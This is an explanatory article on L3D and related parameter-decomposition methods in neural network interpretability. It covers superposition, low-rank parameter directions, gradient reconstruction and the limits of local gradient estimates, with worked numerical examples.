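# Low-rank parameter circuits and Tucker decomposition in neural network interpretability

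## Weights, circuits and directions in parameter space

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs by breaking them into parts people can understand. While most work in that branch studies the signals that pass through a network as it runs, parameter decomposition studies the weights, the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. It tries to split them into circuits, parts that each carry out one computation and that the network uses on only some inputs. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) proposed one such method, L3D, in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. L3D describes each circuit as a parameter direction, a list with one number for every weight under study, and restricts these directions to low rank.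 Roughly, a low-rank piece of a network responds to few patterns in its input and produces few patterns in its output.

### Weight matrices, activations and features

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a weight matrix (a rectangular grid of learned numbers), adds a learned list called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function. ReLU, a common choice, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, which change with the input while the weights stay the same. Each position in the list of activations is a neuron.

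A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or a mention of a particular person. There is no agreed definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature as "a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron", and acknowledges that this is slightly circular. It also assumes that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If two features have directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ and are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activations are $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$.

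One might expect a layer with two neurons to hold two features at most. Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to see whether it could hold five. The network compresses a list $x$ of five feature strengths into two hidden activations, then tries to recover the original list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Here $W$ is a 2-by-5 matrix whose columns are the five feature directions, and $W^\top$ is its transpose. When the features were always present, the trained network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions, so that they overlap, is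 called superposition.

Rarity matters because features that are present together can interfere with each other. Suppose five features have directions of length one that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, numbered in order. When only feature 1 is present, at full strength, multiplying by $W^\top$ gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' values and ReLU removes the negative ones, which leaves feature 1 at 0.69 (longer directions can make up the loss) and the rest at zero. When features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, each comes to only 0.19, because they point in nearly opposite directions, while feature 2, which lies between them, comes to 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, the output contains only feature 2, which was absent from the input.

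But if each feature appears independently on one input in ten, two or more appear together on only about 8% of inputs, so the network can store three extra features with only occasional errors. Without the ReLU, overlap of either sign causes errors, and Elhage and colleagues show that storing extra features then never reduces the overall loss.

The two-dimensional example is unusually crowded. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$, so a layer with hundreds of neurons could in principle represent a great many features with little interference. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of their toy model carries over to real networks. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, consider the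 evidence for superposition in neural networks now ample.

### Why decompose the weights

Researchers usually respond to superposition by searching the activations for the hidden directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Applied to the pentagon network, it might well find all five feature directions, but it would not show how the network computes the features or whether any later layer uses them. Chrisman and colleagues argue for studying weights because activations capture the features that a circuit extracts but show little of the mechanism that extracted them.

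*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, argues a stronger version of the worry: a dictionary can find structure that belongs to the data and plays no part in the network's computation. The post therefore distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. A reader's comment on the post gives an example. Suppose the data lie along a complicated curve in a plane, and a layer only rotates the plane. A dictionary trained on the activations before and after the layer will still split the curve into many separate features, even though the layer's computation is a single rotation.

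*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) raises a related problem about circuits. Even if a dictionary yields features that are rarely active, there may still be many connections between the features of one layer and those of the next. A bigger dictionary also tends to split features into finer ones, which adds connections even when the layer itself is very simple.

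There is a practical side too. Many activation-based methods replace a layer with a simpler function that imitates it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that such a stand-in has a different mathematical form from the real layer, so it is hard to tell from it which weights to edit in order to change a behaviour, or what the network will do on unfamiliar data. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review these difficulties at length. (The same few people wrote much of this literature, it should be said; Bushnaq and Sharkey are on most of the papers.)

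None of this rules out studying activations. In the discussion of the Apollo post, one commenter points out that a layer's activations contain everything the model needs for its prediction, so they are a reasonable place to start, and the post's defenders concede that its argument is not conclusive. Another commenter objects that weights alone carry no meaning, and that you cannot judge whether a classifier that separates A from B is safe without knowing what A and B are. That seems right, but the objection is weaker against L3D, which runs real inputs through the network and identifies what each direction does from the inputs it affects most.

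Another challenge comes from research on individual neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that neurons are far more understandable than the field had supposed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such readings can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. Using separate evidence, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the layers that follow the multiply-then-bend recipe above) are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. If neurons are this easy to interpret, sorting the weights by neuron gets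 further than most work on parameter decomposition assumes. It would still leave unexplained the computations spread over many neurons, for which a direction in weight space is most useful.

### The weights as one long vector

A network's weights and biases, listed in any fixed order, form a single long vector. The pentagon network has ten weights in $W$ and five biases, so its vector has fifteen entries. Every possible setting of the network is a point in a fifteen-dimensional space, called its parameter space, and training follows a path through that space. A language model's parameter space has millions or billions of dimensions.

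A parameter direction $v$ is another list of the same length. Moving the network along $v$ by $\delta$ means adding $\delta$ times each entry of $v$ to the matching weight, so that the network computes $f(x, W + \delta v)$ instead of $f(x, W)$, where $W$ here stands for all the weights together. For the pentagon network, let $v$ hold the two weights in feature 1's column and zeros everywhere else. Moving by $\delta = -1$ sets that column to zero. An input with only feature 1 present now produces zero output, while an input with any other single feature present produces the same output as before. L3D looks for directions like this one, which affect the output for some inputs and not for others.

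In that example one could have skipped the vector and simply listed the two weights. Chrisman and colleagues make this point about the pentagon model themselves: its *features* overlap, but its *circuits* do not, since each weight serves only one of them. In general a direction is not a subset of the weights. Consider a network with two weights and the output

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2,$$

and suppose that its inputs are always multiples of either $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$. Moving the weights along the direction $(1,-1)$ adds $\delta$ to $w_1$ and takes $\delta$ from $w_2$. On the input $(1,1)$ the two changes cancel and $y$ stays put; on the input $(1,-1)$ it rises by $2\delta$. The direction $(1,1)$ does the reverse. Here are two circuits, each of which matters for one kind of input, and both of them use both weights. No division of the weights into groups could separate them.

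Chrisman and colleagues call it circuit superposition when circuits share weights or, more generally, when their directions are not perpendicular, and they think it very likely occurs in real networks. In a more realistic example from Braun and colleagues, a model might store the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons in several layers, yet a single vector in parameter space would still implement it. L3D's term for a parameter direction is "subnetwork", which can mislead by suggesting a set of connections cut out of the whole. Bushnaq and colleagues refer to "subsets" of a network's parameters, but explain in a footnote that they use the word loosely.

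### Outer products, rank and singular values

The outer product of two vectors is the grid of all products of an entry of the first with an entry of the second. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&2&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2&1\\4&4&2\\4&4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row of the matrix is a multiple of $(2,2,1)$, and every column is a multiple of $(1,2,2)$. All it can do as a weight matrix is measure how much of the pattern $(2,2,1)$ the input contains and output that much of the pattern $(1,2,2)$.

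The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. The matrix

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}8&2&-2\\10&7&2\\4&10&8\end{pmatrix} = 2\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&2&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

looks as if it has nine independent entries, but two outer products suffice. One would not, because the rows of $M$ are not multiples of each other, so the rank is 2. A 3-by-3 matrix can have rank 3 at most, and the missing rank shows up as a blind spot: multiply $M$ by the input $(1,-2,2)$ and the result is zero.

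There are many ways to write $M$ as a sum of two outer products. The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives one in which the input patterns are perpendicular to each other, the output patterns are too, and every pattern has length one. Each outer product is multiplied by a singular value, which measures its strength. The patterns in the sum above are already perpendicular and have length 3, so rescaling them to length one gives singular values of $2\times3\times3 = 18$ and $1\times3\times3 = 9$. The third singular value is 0. The rank of any matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values.

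Singular values also show how much error a lower-rank approximation introduces. The best approximation to $M$ by a single outer product keeps the term with singular value 18 and drops the one with singular value 9. The error then has size 9 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which is 45% of the size of $M$, $\sqrt{18^2+9^2}\approx 20.1$. If the second singular value were 0.1, the rank would still be 2, but $M$ would be a rank-one matrix for practical purposes. This distinction matters when interpreting the reported rank of something learned from data, because its singular values are seldom exactly zero.

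SVD does not find circuits by itself. Braun and colleagues show this with the pentagon network, whose matrix $W$ has two rows and therefore rank 2. Its five natural mechanisms are its five columns, each of them an outer product: the column's direction times a list with a 1 in that feature's place and zeros elsewhere. These five rank-one pieces add up to $W$ exactly. SVD can return at most two pieces, whatever the data. (For a perfectly regular pentagon it can't even settle on which two, since both singular values are equal.)

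A parameter direction that covers several weight matrices is one long vector, which can be split and reshaped into matrices of the original shapes, each with its own rank. In L3D, a low-rank circuit is one for which these matrices have low rank.

### Gradients with respect to the weights

L3D uses gradients to find which directions matter on a given input. Like a parameter direction, the gradient of a quantity with respect to the weights is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the quantity changes as that weight alone increases. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives their dot product, which is the rate at which the quantity changes as the weights move along the direction.

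In the earlier two-weight network, with $w_1=3$ and $w_2=1$, the input $(1,1)$ gives an output of $y=4$. If the quantity of interest is the squared distance $D$ between $y$ and a reference value of 2, then $D=4$ and its gradient with respect to the weights is $2(y-2)\,(x_1,x_2) = (4,4)$. The dot product of this gradient with $(1,-1)$ is 0, and with $(1,1)$ it is 8. The gradient predicts changes in $D$ accurately for small steps but less accurately for large ones. For a step of 0.1 along $(1,1)$, the predicted rise is 0.8 and the true rise is 0.84. For a full step of 1, the predicted rise is 8 and the true rise is 12.

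L3D computes gradients of this kind, using another sample's output as the reference, and looks for a set of parameter directions, a few of which can reconstruct the gradient for any one sample. It restricts these directions to low rank, and Chrisman and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, it reduces the number of values to learn, since a full-rank direction needs as many numbers as there are weights under study and L3D has to learn many directions at once. Second, they expect a modular, sparsely active circuit to have lower rank than the full model because it processes fewer features.

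## How parameter directions are learned from gradients

L3D learns its directions much like a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary, except that it reconstructs gradients instead of activations. It computes each gradient for one training input. The gradient describes which weight changes would move the network's output for that input towards or away from a reference output.

### Choosing a reference output

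The network's own unmodified output doesn't work as the reference, even though the goal is to find weight changes that alter it. The distance from an output to itself is zero, the smallest possible distance, and the gradient at a minimum is zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) explain in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that this rules out using the KL divergence, a popular measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare the altered and original outputs in gradient-based circuit finding.

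One way round the problem is to use curvature. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, did this in a precursor of L3D. For each input $x$ they define the per-example Fisher matrix

$$F(x) = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\nabla_W \log p(y\mid x)\,\nabla_W \log p(y\mid x)^\top,$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the answer $y$. In words: take the gradient of each possible answer's log-probability, form its outer product with itself, and average the results, weighted by probability. If the weights move by a small vector $u$, the KL divergence between the old output and the new one is about $\tfrac12 u^\top F(x)\,u$. So $F(x)$ records which weight changes matter for this input, even though the gradient of the divergence is zero.

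For a network with a billion weights, $F(x)$ would have $10^{18}$ entries. Matena and Raffel never build it. They keep only the gradients that make it up and use a random projection to compress each one to between about 8,000 and 16,000 numbers. Then they look for vectors $h_j$, shared by all inputs, such that

$$F(x_i) \approx \sum_j c_{ij}\,h_j h_j^\top, \qquad c_{ij}\ge 0.$$

Once they have undone the projection, each $h_j$ is a parameter direction, and $c_{ij}$ measures how much input $i$ relies on it.

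L3D uses ordinary gradients and changes the reference output instead. Chrisman and colleagues considered three candidates. A uniform output, with the same value in every position, ignores what the network's outputs usually look like, which biases the method towards directions that affect unusually high or low outputs. The mean output over the training data (or over a batch) is closer to the data, but the network may never produce it. If a network always outputs either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, the mean is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which doesn't show that exactly one entry is always 1.

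The remaining candidate is the output of another randomly drawn sample, which is always realistic. Chrisman and colleagues chose it as the most principled and least biased of the three. A sample's gradient changes each time it is paired with a different sample, and this noise could slow training, but they did not find that it did. In early prototypes, all three candidates gave reasonable results on toy models, though they did not test this rigorously.

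For a sample $x_i$ and a reference output $y_r$, the divergence gradient is then

$$g_i = \nabla_W D\big(f(x_i, W),\, y_r\big)\Big|_{W=W_0},$$

where $W_0$ stands for the trained weights and $D$ is the divergence. Chrisman and colleagues use a normalised squared error for toy models and the KL divergence for networks that output probabilities.

The chain rule shows what the reference does. If the network has outputs $f_1, f_2, \dots$, then

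$$\nabla_W D = \sum_o \frac{\partial D}{\partial f_o}\,\nabla_W f_o .$$

The reference affects the gradient only through the factors $\partial D/\partial f_o$. For a squared distance, each factor is twice the difference between the sample's output and the reference in position $o$. If the two differ mainly in one position, the gradient mainly reflects the weights that affect that position. Over many draws, the gradients cover many mixtures of outputs.

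Using gradients for more than the top answer probably matters. Matena and Raffel also tried a version of their method that takes less compute and uses only the gradient of the top answer's log-probability. On a task with ten question topics, the network made the same prediction on all 16 top examples for 95% of the components found by this version, compared with 36% of those found with the full Fisher matrices.

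A single gradient is heavily biased towards the answer the network is already most likely to give. L3D also uses one gradient at a time, but its reference keeps changing. Chrisman and colleagues do not compare the two approaches directly.

### One training step

Let $n_w$ be the number of weights under study and $n_v$ the number of directions to learn. L3D learns two matrices. $V^{in}$ ($n_v \times n_w$) turns a gradient into one coefficient per direction, and $V^{out}$ ($n_w \times n_v$) turns the coefficients back into a gradient. The columns of $V^{out}$ are the parameter directions. (An appendix to the L3D paper swaps the two shapes, but only the shapes given here fit the equations.) Both matrices are stored in a compressed Tucker form, which does not change the steps below.

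1. Draw a batch of samples and pair each sample $x_i$ with a random partner $x_r$.
2. Compute the divergence gradient $g_i$ at the trained weights, with $y_r = f(x_r, W_0)$ as the reference.
3. Compute the coefficients $c_i = V^{in} g_i$.
4. Pool the coefficients of all samples and all directions in the batch. Keep the largest in absolute value and set the rest to zero.
5. Rebuild each gradient as $\hat g_i = V^{out}\Lambda_i c_i$, where $\Lambda_i$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coefficient kept and a 0 for each one dropped.
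6. Compute the reconstruction error and adjust $V^{in}$ and $V^{out}$ to reduce it:

$$L = \frac{\lVert g - \hat g\rVert_2}{\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

7. Rescale every column of $V^{out}$ to length one.

The network's own weights stay at $W_0$ throughout.

Because step 4 pools coefficients across the batch, $k$ is a fraction of the batch's coefficients, not a fixed number per sample. With 32 samples, 100 directions and $k=0.1$, L3D keeps 320 of 3,200 coefficients, an average of ten per sample, but one sample may use twenty and another two. Pooling also lets samples with long gradients take up more than their share, since L3D does not rescale gradients. Matena and Raffel rescale each example's Fisher matrix to the same size, because otherwise a few examples with large matrices, usually atypical ones, dominate the fit. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026), which decomposes a language model's training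 gradients in a similar way, rescales each gradient to length one.

Chrisman and colleagues rescale $V^{out}$ to keep the two matrices similar in magnitude. The rescaling also makes the coefficients comparable. Without it, doubling a row of $V^{in}$ and halving the matching column of $V^{out}$ would leave the rebuilt gradient unchanged but double the coefficient, making that direction more likely to survive step 4.

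$V^{in}$ is learned because the dot product of a gradient with each direction can give the wrong coefficients when the directions are not perpendicular. For example, suppose the directions are $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ and the gradient is $(1,0)$. The gradient equals the first direction, so the coefficients should be 1 and 0, but its dot product with the second direction is 0.6. If $V^{in}$ has the rows $(1,-0.75)$ and $(0,1.25)$, multiplying it by the gradient gives the correct coefficients.

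### A small example

The two-weight network $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with weights $(3,1)$ will do for a complete pass. The sample is $(1,1)$, with output 4, and its random partner is $(1,-1)$, with output 2. If $D$ is the plain squared distance, the divergence gradient is $g=(4,4)$. Suppose that training is under way, and that both matrices currently equal

$$V^{in} = V^{out} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

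so that the two directions are $v_1=(0.6,0.8)$ and $v_2=(0.8,-0.6)$. The coefficients are

$$V^{in}g = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\times4+0.8\times4\\0.8\times4-0.6\times4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}5.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

If top-k selection keeps only the larger one, the rebuilt gradient is $5.6\,v_1 = (3.36, 4.48)$. It differs from the true gradient by $(0.64,-0.48)$, which has length 0.8. The true gradient has length 5.66, so the reconstruction error is about 14%. Training can lower this error by turning $v_1$, and the matching row of $V^{in}$, towards $(1,1)$. The error is zero when they point exactly in that direction.

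If we swap the two samples, so that $(1,-1)$ is the sample and 4 is the reference, the gradient becomes $(-4,4)$ and the coefficients become 0.8 and −5.6. The gradient now lies mainly along $v_2$, so the two kinds of input produce gradients along different directions.

### What a learned direction means

The minus sign in −5.6 is arbitrary. Reversing $v_2$ and the matching row of $V^{in}$ changes the coefficient to +5.6 and leaves the rebuilt gradient the same. L3D is as likely to find a direction as its opposite, so nobody can tell from the direction alone which way strengthens a computation and which weakens it. Rosser had the same problem and tested every direction both ways.

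The directions also don't have to add up to the network's weights. In the example they add up to $(1.4, 0.2)$, while the weights are $(3,1)$, and the reconstruction error doesn't penalise the difference. L3D reconstructs per-sample gradients, not the weights themselves, as Christensen and Smith (2025) note in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) does require its pieces to add up to the weights, so a piece can be removed by subtracting it. An L3D direction has length one and an arbitrary sign, so it doesn't show how far to move the weights to switch a computation off.

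To find out what a direction does, Chrisman and colleagues look at the samples it affects most. They define the impact of direction $v_k$ on sample $x_i$, for a reference $y_j$, as the size of its coefficient, and then average over $n_j$ random references:

$$I(x_i, v_k) = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{j=1}^{n_j}\Big| V^{in}_{k,:}\,\nabla_W D\big(f(x_i,W),\,y_j\big)\Big| .$$

Here $V^{in}_{k,:}$ is row $k$ of $V^{in}$. In the example, a reference output of 2 gives sample $(1,1)$ an impact of 5.6 for $v_1$ and 0.8 for $v_2$. If the reference is instead −4, the output for input $(-1,-1)$, the impacts are 22.4 and 3.2. The averages over the two references are 14 and 2. The absolute value is necessary because references above and below the sample's output give coefficients of opposite sign, which would otherwise cancel.

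As the jump from 5.6 to 22.4 suggests, impact depends on both how strongly the direction affects the sample's output and how far that output lies from the references. A sample can therefore rank high just because its output is unusual.

Intervention is simpler: one runs the network with the weights moved to $W_0 + \delta v_k$, as in the earlier examples.

The direction $v_1$ is already fairly selective, even though it is only half-trained. Moving the example network by $\delta=1$ along $v_1$ raises the output for $(1,1)$ from 4 to 5.4 and lowers the output for $(1,-1)$ from 2 to 1.8.

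### How far a local gradient can be trusted

L3D takes every gradient at a single point, the trained weights, but an intervention moves the network away from that point. For a step $\delta$ along a direction $v$, the change in divergence is

$$\Delta D \approx \delta\, g^\top v + \tfrac12\,\delta^2\, v^\top H v,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $D$ with respect to the weights. L3D uses only the first term. The second accounts for the shortfall in the earlier calculation with the two-weight network: for a step along $(1,1)$, it is half the size of the first at $\delta=1$ and a twentieth of it at $\delta=0.1$.

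A gradient can miss an effect altogether, as well as get its size wrong. Consider a single unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+2)$, with $w=-3$. On the input $x=1$ the sum is −1, so the output is 0. Small changes to $w$ don't change the output, so the gradient is zero. But setting $w$ to zero raises the output to 2, because the weight was keeping the unit off. L3D could still learn the direction from inputs such as $x=0.5$, where the unit is on, but it would treat the direction as irrelevant to $x=1$.

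Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that local gradients may fail for some circuits, but they hope that averaging over random references will smooth out the effects of an irregular loss landscape. I don't see how it could in a case like this one.

By the chain rule, changing the reference changes only the factors $\partial D/\partial f_o$ in the gradient of $D$, because the network's derivatives $\nabla_W f_o$ are still evaluated at $W_0$. When the network's derivatives are zero there, the gradient is zero for every reference.

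Chrisman and colleagues expect local gradients to work because of the shape of the loss landscape, the surface that gives the training loss for every setting of the weights. According to singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models like neural networks, large networks are highly degenerate, meaning that many different settings of the weights achieve the same minimal loss. Training also tends to end in places where the loss is flat in many directions. Chrisman and colleagues conjecture that a network this degenerate over the whole training set is even more degenerate on any subset of it. They also suspect that large networks have more weights than they need, which would make their flat regions wide, but warn that a future training method might remove this property.

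This is a good reason to expect that many directions do not matter for a given input, but a weaker reason to think the gradient identifies them correctly, since a direction can be flat at $W_0$ and steep a little further away.

Their other argument is empirical and relies mainly on attribution patching. Activation patching replaces one activation in a network with its value on a different input and measures how the output changes, which takes a separate run for every activation. Attribution patching estimates all these changes at once by multiplying each activation's gradient by the difference between its two values. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that it clearly beat the other fast approximations they tried. Syed and colleagues found that it recovered known circuits better overall than a slower method based on activation patching. Chrisman and colleagues add that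 steering vectors, which are differences between activations on paired inputs, still guide a model's behaviour when researchers scale them up beyond the original difference.

The same studies also report cases where the estimate fails. Syed and colleagues found that estimated and true effects correlated only weakly on one task ($R^2 = 0.27$) and that the estimates tended to be too high. Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which the estimate misses important components. In the first, as in the ReLU example, an attention weight (which sets how much a language model draws on an earlier word) is close to its limit and barely responds to small changes. In the second, a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers, so a small error in either can make the total look negligible.

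In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to the second-order term and showed that this term comes from the layers after the patched component, not the component itself. They correct the first-order estimate by calculating the second-order term and adding it. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one cut the error by up to 82% on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They also use the ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate to flag unreliable cases. One could calculate the same ratio for a step along an L3D direction.

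All of that evidence concerns activations; for weights, the best evidence outside L3D comes from the two related methods. Matena and Raffel moved language models along their directions and found that, on four tasks, predictions changed on average 12 to 45 times as much for a direction's top examples as for random ones, taking the better of the two signs. Rosser fine-tuned a language model with four billion parameters, found 500 directions in the gradients of its training documents, and tested five of them. Moving along one raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and another reduced the rate at which the model asked for missing input from 50% to zero. At the largest steps along a third direction, the model stopped producing coherent text. These results suggest that directions found from local information can still work over steps large enough to be useful, at least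 for some behaviours.

Within months of L3D, two of its authors moved away from gradient-based attributions. In their work on stochastic parameter decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues say these attributions are often poor approximations, and they cite the same two attribution-patching papers that L3D cites in support. Both readings can be right, because an estimate can rank components well and still get the sizes of their effects wrong. Their method removes pieces of the weights, wholly or partly and in random combinations, and checks whether the output changes. A piece counts as unused on an input only if removing it entirely leaves the output unchanged. The weight in the ReLU example would therefore count as used on $x=1$, even though its gradient there is zero.

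## Why a modular circuit might have low rank

L3D fixes the rank of its parameter directions before training starts, so it can find a circuit whole only if the circuit fits within that rank. The argument that a modular circuit will fit, because it processes few features, takes up one sentence of the paper by Chrisman and colleagues. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. A modular circuit handles few features.
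2. Few features span few directions in the space of activations.
3. If a circuit's weights matter on only $r$ input directions, a matrix of rank at most $r$ can do the same work.

The statement about $r$ directions is a small theorem. The other two are claims about trained networks, and both have exceptions.

### The projection argument

Suppose a circuit reads its input through a weight matrix $W$, and every activation vector it has to deal with lies in a space $S$ of $r$ dimensions. Pick $r$ perpendicular directions of length one that span $S$, make them the columns of a matrix $Q$, and let $P = QQ^\top$. Multiplying a vector by $P$ keeps the part that lies in $S$ and removes the part perpendicular to it. For any $h$ in $S$, therefore, $Ph = h$, and

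$$(WP)h = W(Ph) = Wh.$$

So $WP$ gives the same output as $W$ on every input the circuit handles. The rank of $WP$ is at most $r$ because $WP = (WQ)Q^\top$ is a sum of $r$ outer products, one for each column of $Q$.

For a worked case, take a full-rank matrix and a circuit that reads a single feature, in the direction $(1,2,2)$:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&3&1\\1&0&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad WP=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}4\\8\\5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

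Both matrices turn the input $(1,2,2)$ into $(4,8,5)$. On the perpendicular input $(2,-1,0)$ they differ: $W$ gives $(3,-3,2)$ and $WP$ gives zero.

$W$ itself still has rank 3. The proof shows that a low-rank matrix would be enough for the circuit, but it doesn't show that the trained weights have low rank. Whatever $W$ does in the other directions may belong to other circuits. This isn't a problem for L3D, because its directions don't have to sum to the weights.

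The same argument applies to the output. If later layers respond to only $q$ directions of the output, let $P'$ be the projection onto those directions. Replacing $W$ with $P'W$ then changes nothing downstream, and $P'WP$ has rank at most $\min(r, q)$. So a circuit needs few features on only one side, input or output, to have low rank. For example, a circuit that takes thousands of words as input but outputs only "this text is French" can have rank one.

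### Where features and directions come apart

Counting features gives the right number of directions only if each feature has one direction of its own. Braun and colleagues point out that some representations appear to be multidimensional, and a multidimensional feature needs several directions. Features can also share dimensions. The five features of the pentagon network span only two, so no circuit in its hidden layer can need an input rank above two.

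Nonlinearity is a bigger problem. Suppose two ReLU neurons both read a feature of strength $x$, one with a bias of 0 and the other with a bias of −1. Their activations are $(1,0)$ when $x=1$ and $(2,1)$ when $x=2$. These are not multiples of each other, so the next weight matrix receives two directions from a single feature. With more neurons and other biases, there could be many.

The projection argument applies to one of L3D's test cases, a network with four hidden layers of ten neurons that squares each of its five inputs. Chrisman and colleagues see no inherent reason for its circuits to have low rank, and the argument supports their view for the middle of the network. Each of the five circuits needs only rank one in the first matrix, where it takes one input, and in the last, where it produces one output. In between, the hidden activations trace a curve as the input varies, and that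 curve may span up to ten dimensions.

Superposition weakens the argument in another way, because the activations also contain features unrelated to the circuit. In the worked case above, suppose an unrelated feature has the direction $(0,1,0)$. It isn't perpendicular to $(1,2,2)$, so $WP$ turns it into $(0.89, 1.78, 1.11)$, a weak version of the circuit's normal output. A different low-rank matrix could map that particular feature to zero, but when there are more features than dimensions, none can map all the unrelated features to zero.

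Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower limit for this cross-talk. If $F$ features share $n$ dimensions and a linear readout recovers each at full strength, the mean squared cross-talk between pairs is at least

$$\frac{F-n}{n(F-1)}.$$

For the pentagon this comes to 0.375, exactly the average of $0.31^2$ and $0.81^2$. With 2,560 features in 256 dimensions it is 0.0035, so the typical cross-talk from any one feature is about 6%. Several features are usually present at once, which increases the interference. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) reports that a readout picks up interference of order $\sqrt{s/n}$ when $s$ features are present in $n$ dimensions. For 20 features in 256 dimensions that is about 0.28. A low-rank circuit in such a network therefore only approximates the original, and it needs something like a threshold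 to remove the interference.

### The rank of a gradient

There is a second argument for low rank that makes no assumptions about features. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For one token, a layer computes $z = Wh$. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ affects only $z_i$, at a rate of $h_j$, so the gradient of the divergence with respect to that weight is $\delta_i h_j$, where $\delta_i$ is the derivative of the divergence with respect to $z_i$. The whole gradient is $\delta h^\top$, a single outer product. Since the model applies the same matrix to every token, a text of $T$ tokens gives

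$$\nabla_W D = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t h_t^\top,$$

which has rank at most $T$.

Chrisman and colleagues trained L3D on texts of 16 tokens when they decomposed part of a small language model. They allowed each direction a rank of 25 in attention matrices with roughly 250 rows and columns. No text's gradient could exceed rank 16 in any of these matrices, so the limit would never have stopped a direction from matching a single gradient exactly. (Image networks are different. A convolution applies the same filter at every position, which adds an outer product for each position, and one image can easily produce a gradient of full rank.)

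But L3D has far fewer directions than texts, so many texts have to share each one. The gradients of two texts can add up to a matrix of rank 32, and those of sixteen texts to one of full rank. It happens even in two dimensions:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

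How much the rank grows depends on what the texts have in common. Suppose the activations in every text contain the same feature $u$, which the circuit reads, plus other features that vary between texts. If the varying parts average out, they leave an outer product with $u$ on the input side, which a low-rank direction can capture. If the circuit reads hundreds of features, a different few in each text, averaging doesn't make the result low-rank. So for a direction shared across texts, the gradient argument still relies on the assumption that the circuit handles few features.

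Nor does a rank-one gradient mean that only one circuit is at work. Suppose two circuits act on the same token, so that $h = h_1 + h_2$ and $\delta = \delta_1 + \delta_2$. Then

$$\delta h^\top = \delta_1h_1^\top + \delta_2h_2^\top + \delta_1h_2^\top + \delta_2h_1^\top.$$

The terms $\delta_1h_1^\top$ and $\delta_2h_2^\top$ belong to the two circuits. The other two join one circuit's input to the other circuit's output. They appear in the gradient even if the network has no such connections, because adding them would change its output on this token. If the two inputs are perpendicular and equally long, and likewise $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, all four terms have the same size. Rebuilding the gradient from the two correct circuit directions then leaves an error of 71%. L3D must either leave that error or use extra directions for combinations of circuits. The problem is smaller when circuits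 rarely act together, and Chrisman and colleagues attribute the error in their simplest toy model to samples with several features present.

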